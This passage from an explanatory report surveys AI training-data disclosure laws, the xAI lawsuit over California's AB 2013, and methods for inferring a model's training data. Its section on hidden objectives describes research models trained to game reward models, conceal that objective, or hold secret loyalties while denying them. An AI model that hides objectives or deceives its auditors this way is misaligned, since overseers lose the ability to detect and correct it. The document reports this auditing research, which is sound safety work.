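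The first reported use of these powers came in September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests to unnamed developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the rule on summaries. Neither account reports any fines.

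### Voluntary disclosure and the transparency index

Model and system cards have no required fields, so each company decides what to include. OpenAI disclosed the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, according to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 described their training data only very briefly. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on the same page.

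The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building and releasing their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive.

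That edition includes Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which quotes Anthropic's description of its data sources. These include paid contractors, data-labelling services, users who have allowed training, and data Anthropic generated itself. The index is useful for comparing companies' openness, but readers can't judge the balance of opinions in the data from a list of sources like this. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model was free of a particular slant.

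### xAI's lawsuit and the case for secrecy

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argues that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. The company says that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Even a partial list of sources, it later added, could tell rivals what data to collect.

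California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The advocacy group CAIDP also objects, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own proprietary information. This is a good answer if xAI is claiming the documents themselves, but a weaker one if it is claiming how it selected them, because a valuable mixture can consist entirely of public documents.

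On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. California must still show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, because the evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions.

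California argues that the summaries help people work out where a model's biases come from, but it defends the burden on xAI by stressing how general the summaries are. A list of broad groups is unlikely to help someone trace a bias. More detailed summaries would be more useful but would also strengthen the trade-secret claim. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

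Privacy is also a good reason to withhold office emails and chat logs, because publishing them would expose the people who wrote them, but developers could still disclose what share of the training data came from chats. Security is a good reason to withhold some source names, because a detailed list could show an attacker which small forum had a large weight and was therefore a good place to plant text. Broad shares for each kind of data would reveal much less, so neither concern is a good reason to withhold every proportion.

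Copyright law gives companies a strong motive not to disclose their training data. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok had used pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Naming a dataset can give such plaintiffs evidence. In August, the AI Accountability Lab noted that none of the summaries it had found mentioned data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Disclosure poses a real legal risk to developers, but one stated purpose of the EU rule is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so avoiding lawsuits can't justify an exception to it.

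The case for disclosure goes beyond copyright. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in the appeal. The brief argues that large companies control information about systems that increasingly affect what people read, and that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. Summaries of training data can meet that need only if they include facts that help explain a model's behaviour.

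### What would help explain a model's values

Neither law regulates a model's values. xAI alleged that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints indirectly by targeting their training data, but Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this. He accepted that some consumers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, and said they were entitled to do so.

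The required fields mostly serve copyright and privacy. The Commission also wants the summaries to help businesses assess how diverse the data is and to help researchers study a model's limitations, but the fields for these purposes are weak. Developers must describe the languages in the data, but need to add regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is relevant and easy to obtain. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that its data aims for "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", which doesn't show whose views are common in it.

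The most useful addition would be the weight of each major source at each stage of training. Suppose two developers both use licensed archives, synthetic text and user data. They could give identical answers on the EU form, even with these mixtures:

| Share of training examples (invented numbers) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed news in midtraining | 2% | 30% |
| Synthetic answers in fine-tuning | 15% | 90% |
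| Users' ratings in preference training | 60% | 1% |

A tester who saw these shares would first check Developer A's model for sycophancy, because users' ratings supply most of its preference data. For Developer B's model, the tester would first look for omissions it has in common with the model that wrote the synthetic answers, and compare its political answers with the licensed newspapers' editorials.

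Developers could also publish the ages, countries, professions and political views of the people who rate answers, aggregated so that nobody can be identified. The EU form has a field for data that people label or create, but OpenAI mentions only its staff, vendors and "experienced professionals" in its answer for GPT-5.5. It published more in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described the ages and nationalities of InstructGPT's contractors.

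Developers should also publish the instructions they give raters, such as OpenAI's 2022 instruction to put helpfulness before truthfulness when labelling training data. If a model grades the answers, developers should publish its marking scheme. A developer could keep its test questions secret and still disclose that the scheme rewards validating the user's views.

To protect trade secrets, regulators could let developers report each share as a range, as the EU form already does for total size. Wide ranges would be enough to tell Developer A from Developer B, but they could hide a small source with a large effect. In the experiment with AI clerks, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples reversed a model's choices, but the reported range would have been "under 10%" both before and after the change.

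## What outsiders can infer from the model itself

Training summaries leave out how much of each source a developer used, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular newspaper has to look for traces in the model. Which tests they can run depends on their access to it. Anyone can question a commercial chatbot, and some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answers. Anyone with the hardware can inspect and retrain an open-weight model, but few developers publish the training data as well.

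### Completing known text

Surveys and dilemmas can show a model's preferences but not its training data. A memorisation test checks whether the model can complete a passage that it would be unlikely to guess. Waight and colleagues used one to look for Chinese state media in the training data of commercial models. They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its continuation with the real ending. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

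Some endings are easy to guess, so the researchers ran the same test on about 1,000 phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones, even though the state phrases were less predictable by a standard statistical measure. This is good evidence that the models had trained on state text or copies of it, but it can't show how much of that text they trained on or which websites the text came from.

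*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, repeats the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher completion rates. The scoring is fairly lenient: an ending counts if less than 40% of it differs from the original, so a ten-character ending passes with three wrong characters. The scoring program also now looks for the ending anywhere in the answer, so longer answers have more chances to match, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The newer models were also told to continue the text without commenting on it. Some of the increase may therefore come from changes to the test. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones is more reliable, because each model answered both under the same conditions.

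Failing the test is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a text. The original five models failed on more than 90% of the phrases even when they had probably seen the text. If a newspaper tested a model on 50 phrases from its archive, and the model had a 3% chance of completing each one, there would be a 22% chance that it completed none of them (0.97⁵⁰). A model could also pick up a newspaper's outlook without being able to recite any of its sentences.

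### Estimating proportions from a tokenizer

Companies often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the model closed, because customers need it to estimate the cost of a request. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used tokenizers to estimate the proportions of languages and kinds of text in the tokenizers' training data.

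Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. Then it counts and merges again, thousands of times. The tokenizer stores these merges in order, so the list records which pair was most common at each step. GPT-4o's 52nd merge, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break, which is how many lines of computer code end.

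Suppose a tokenizer's training text was a mixture of English and the programming language Python, in which these pairs occur at different rates.

| Pair (invented counts per 1,000 characters) | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| th | 20 | 4 |
| ): | 1 | 25 |
| in | 15 | 6 |

Let e be the share of English. If the first merge was "th", that pair must have been at least as common as "):" in the mixture, so 20e + 4(1 − e) ≥ e + 25(1 − e), and e is at least 52.5%. If the second merge was "):", that pair must have been at least as common as "in", so e + 25(1 − e) ≥ 15e + 6(1 − e), and e is at most 57.6%. Two merges therefore narrow the share of English to a range about five percentage points wide. Hayase and colleagues used thousands of merges. Their sample texts never matched the hidden data exactly, so they looked for the proportions that violated such inequalities the least.

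One method estimates the mix of text used to train a tokenizer from the tokenizer itself. Researchers first tested it on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. Their error figures work out to about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages and 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of text, such as books, web pages and code. Languages are easier to tell apart because they share fewer common letter pairs. The researchers then estimated that the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and 3% non-English text, while GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. They estimated that an early Claude tokenizer's data was 58% code and 4% non-English text.

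These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for its first Llama model came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. The estimates from its tokenizer were 11% and 23%, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different collection. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which therefore can't be used to check GPT-3's published mixture, and Llama 3's tokenizer took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's. Anthropic has kept its tokenizers closed since Claude 3. Developers also build the tokenizer before training the model, so it may contain no trace of chat logs or synthetic answers added later.

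Newer methods extract more detail from the same file. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate how often each token occurred in the hidden corpus, with an average error of 3% in the best case. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) test whether a particular dataset helped to build a tokenizer. They look for strings that are common in the dataset but rare elsewhere. For example, if an airline's internal abbreviation had its own token, the tokenizer's training data might have included the airline's archive. To judge whether such matches are surprising, they train 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers on known datasets. This could help the owner of an archive, but someone who has never seen the archive wouldn't know which strings to look for. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language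 Models Pretraining* (2026), concludes that methods for inferring hidden mixtures are still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

### Membership inference and its false successes

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester uses the model to calculate a score for the text, and guesses that the model trained on it if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the average log probability the model gives the text's tokens, since training on a text makes its tokens more likely. The test usually requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

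Researchers often measure how well a test identifies training data by the AUC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Many early tests compared texts from different periods. WikiMIA, a popular one, used Wikipedia material from before 2017 as the training texts and material from after 2023 as the texts from outside the training data. A program could separate the two groups by looking for the names of recent events, without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple classifiers did this on the datasets then in use. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets they examined.

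Methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data score lower when the training and non-training texts are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date, until a classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance. It then tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68, where chance is 0.5. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed scores by up to 0.42, more than twice the best method's margin over chance. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a fair comparison from a single checkpoint, by testing text the model had already trained on against text from the same shuffled collection that it had not yet reached.

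Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace that a single document leaves in a model. They reran the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, 50 billion tokens, with extra documents swapped in. To select these, they randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs similar in length, source and difficulty. The developer's released run used the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, so it served as a comparison that had never trained on the added documents.

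For documents that the model saw once, training raised the log probability of each token by 0.022 on average, which makes a token about 2% more likely. Scientific papers that the researchers had never added to the training data gained 0.042, nearly twice as much, because the model had trained on other papers like them. A publisher that finds a model unusually good at predicting its articles therefore can't conclude that the model trained on them.

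Even with the twin for comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of the added documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If a publisher tested 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. More refined scoring with a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 31%. But no outsider has a twin of a commercial model, and without any comparison model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

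Collections are much easier to detect. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only the published checkpoint from before midtraining, the same odds took 87 pairs. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the test detected most documents that the model had seen somewhere between four and eight times. Most of the trace survived the later training that turned the model into an assistant.

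A publisher would still need similar articles that it knew the model had not seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that, without a proper sample of unseen text, nobody can work out how often a test gives false alarms. A publisher could create such a sample by keeping a random half of its new articles offline for a year, though few newspapers could afford to.

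*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that near-copies blur the question of whether a model trained on a particular text, because it may have trained on a paraphrase instead. The difference could be crucial to a copyright claim, but it hardly matters for the model's values, since a republished editorial could influence the model as much as the original. A successful test would show only that the model had trained on the editorial, not that the editorial had changed the model's values.

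### Searching for a hidden objective

With the weights, a researcher can also read a model's activations, as Tam did with Llama, or train it further. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether investigators could identify the objective a model had learned. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, so it optimized for high scores rather than good answers, and to hide that it was doing so.

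Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and failed. A team with the training data that noticed an odd habit in the model's answers could explain it by searching the documents and finding a description of reward models that supposedly rated it highly. The successful teams also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often name.

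People often cite the result as a case for giving auditors access to training data, but the fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. Four teams is also a small sample. The training documents were unusually good clues because they described the quirks explicitly. By contrast, an archive of office emails that taught a model to defer to managers wouldn't include a document explaining this.

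Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

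| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model writes many prompts that get the target to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many openings that the target must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the weights, so a team that can only query a model is more likely to succeed than the 2025 exercise suggests, provided the service lets the team control the prompt this closely. But the comparison did not include a search of the training data, so whether such a search would beat these tools is still unknown.

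The investigator did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When models had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against admitting it, the better tools lost most of their advantage. This is worrying for proprietary data because synthetic answers and users' chats are also examples rather than descriptions, so a tendency learned from them might be hard to find by interviewing the model.

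The planted behaviours also vary in strength. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary Qwen3 14B. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary model. An audit may therefore miss a behaviour because it seldom appears. None of these audits tests which source caused a behaviour, because the researchers planted it themselves.

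### Fully open models as stand-ins

A fully open model comes with its training data, recipe and checkpoints as well as its weights. The best-known family is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of the third generation. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. According to InfoQ (2025), the release includes a 9.3-trillion-token collection for pretraining and a separate one for the later stages.

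Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present Ai2's tracing tool in *OLMoTrace*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works. The tool splits an answer into tokens and, starting from each new word, finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data. The lookup is fast because it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one and shows the user the matching documents. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it matched phrases such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

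A matching phrase may be unrelated to why the model wrote the answer. When the software developer Simon Willison asked OLMo 3 about himself, it made several false claims, and the tool highlighted documents unrelated to him. The tool also fails on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that it did well on very short pieces of code but poorly on longer ones with renamed variables.

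The tool has a more basic problem for studying values, because a preference for secure jobs could come from thousands of articles that share no wording. It also can't trace an omission, such as advice on damp that doesn't mention the landlord, because there is no phrase to look up. But a researcher with the training data could collect its articles on damp and count how many mention landlords' duties. If hardly any do, the gap was probably there before fine-tuning.

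Researchers have already used the data and checkpoints to gather much better evidence than phrase matching provides. Yang and colleagues write that they could not have traced sycophancy through training with only a finished model's weights. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in OLMo's preference data and tested ways to fix it. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the team found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence on social reasoning.

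Open models also let outsiders change the training and observe the effect. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives training speeds per graphics chip of 7,700 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for the 32-billion one. At those speeds, a 50-billion-token midtraining run takes about 1,800 chip-hours for the smaller model and 7,100 for the larger. A matched comparison of training on two kinds of news needs at least two such runs, which a well-funded university group could manage.

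Fully open models can't be trained on the proprietary data at issue, because nobody can publish Spirit Airlines' emails or hundreds of millions of people's ratings. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes real chats from WildChat, but those are public. Open models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the newest family, whose five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

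Outsiders can experiment on an open model such as OLMo as a stand-in for a commercial one, but the results can't confirm why the commercial model behaves as it does. If training OLMo on Enron's emails made it defer to managers, that would show that office email can have this effect, and a tester could then look for the same deference in a commercial model. Finding it would make office email a more plausible cause, but the commercial model might instead have learned deference from its raters. Finding no such effect in OLMo would be even weaker evidence, since a larger model might pick up a pattern that a small one misses. Stand-ins are most useful for narrowing down which explanations to investigate.

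### Access without publication

Developers could let outsiders examine proprietary data without publishing it. The simplest way is to give a vetted auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could repeat analyses that Ceron and colleagues ran on public training sets, such as classifying a random sample of documents by political leaning, and publish only the totals. Readers would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust that the developer had handed over everything.

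A secure query system also keeps the documents hidden from the auditor. The auditor submits a question or a small program, the developer approves it, and the system runs it on the hidden data and returns only a summary. For example, an auditor could ask what share of the articles on damp mention landlords. OpenMined has piloted such a system with outside researchers studying recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Training sets are much larger, but counting documents takes much less computation than training on them.

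Summaries can still leak private information. An auditor who asks how many emails mention a rare illness, and then how many mention it outside one small office, can work out who is ill. The system can prevent this by adding a random error to each answer, but that makes rare viewpoints harder to measure. An error of 50 documents hardly matters if 10,000 articles mention landlords' duties, but it hides the true count if only 30 do.

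Neither arrangement proves that the developer trained the model on the data it showed. As a first step, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single document. This takes almost no effort and keeps the developer from swapping in a different dataset later unnoticed, but the developer could still publish the hash of one dataset and train on another.

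An auditor could check the training itself by rerunning the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints on the declared data and comparing the result with the second checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues showed that part of this is practical by rebuilding the exact order of OLMo 2's training data from its published seed. Rerunning a random 1% of a 50-billion-token stage would take about 71 chip-hours for a model like the larger OLMo 3. But reruns on different machines rarely match perfectly, so the auditor has to allow some difference, which might hide a small undeclared source. Spot checks can also miss undeclared data. If a developer used it in 5 of 100 segments, an auditor who reran ten at random would miss all five 58% of the time.

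With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer could prove mathematically that a model came from a particular hidden dataset, and anyone could check the proof without rerunning the training or seeing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing one took 15 minutes for every training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Even if each step took no longer for a model about a hundred times larger, proving the 23,852 steps of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining would take 248 days, which is far too slow for a commercial language model.

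Such a proof also doesn't show what the dataset contains. An auditor would have to run secure queries on the same data the proof covers to learn whether it leans towards managers or landlords. Even then, someone would have to train a second model on data without that lean to see how the lean had affected the original model, if at all.

| Method | Access needed | Question it can answer | Main failure |
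|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys, dilemmas and audits by chat | Questions to the model | What does the model favour or hide? | Does not identify the source |
| Memorisation test | Questions to the model and a copy of the text | Has the model trained on this text or a copy? | A negative result proves little |
| Tokenizer inference | The published tokenizer | Roughly what mix of languages and kinds of text did the developer use? | The tokenizer's data may differ from the model's |
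| Membership inference | Output probabilities, similar unseen texts and ideally a comparison model | Did the model train on this collection? | Mistakes differences in date or topic for training |
| Audit of internal features | Weights | What has the model learned that it doesn't say? | Often did no better than chat-based tools in AuditBench |
| Study of a fully open model | Public training data, checkpoints and weights | Can this kind of data cause this value? | Lacks the proprietary data |
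| Vetted auditor or secure queries | The developer's permission | What does the hidden data contain, and in what shares? | The developer may show incomplete data |
| Rerunning part of the training | Hidden data, its order and neighbouring checkpoints | Did the developer use the data it declared? | Can miss small or unsampled sources |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A proof from the developer | Did this model come from this hidden dataset? | Far too slow for large models |
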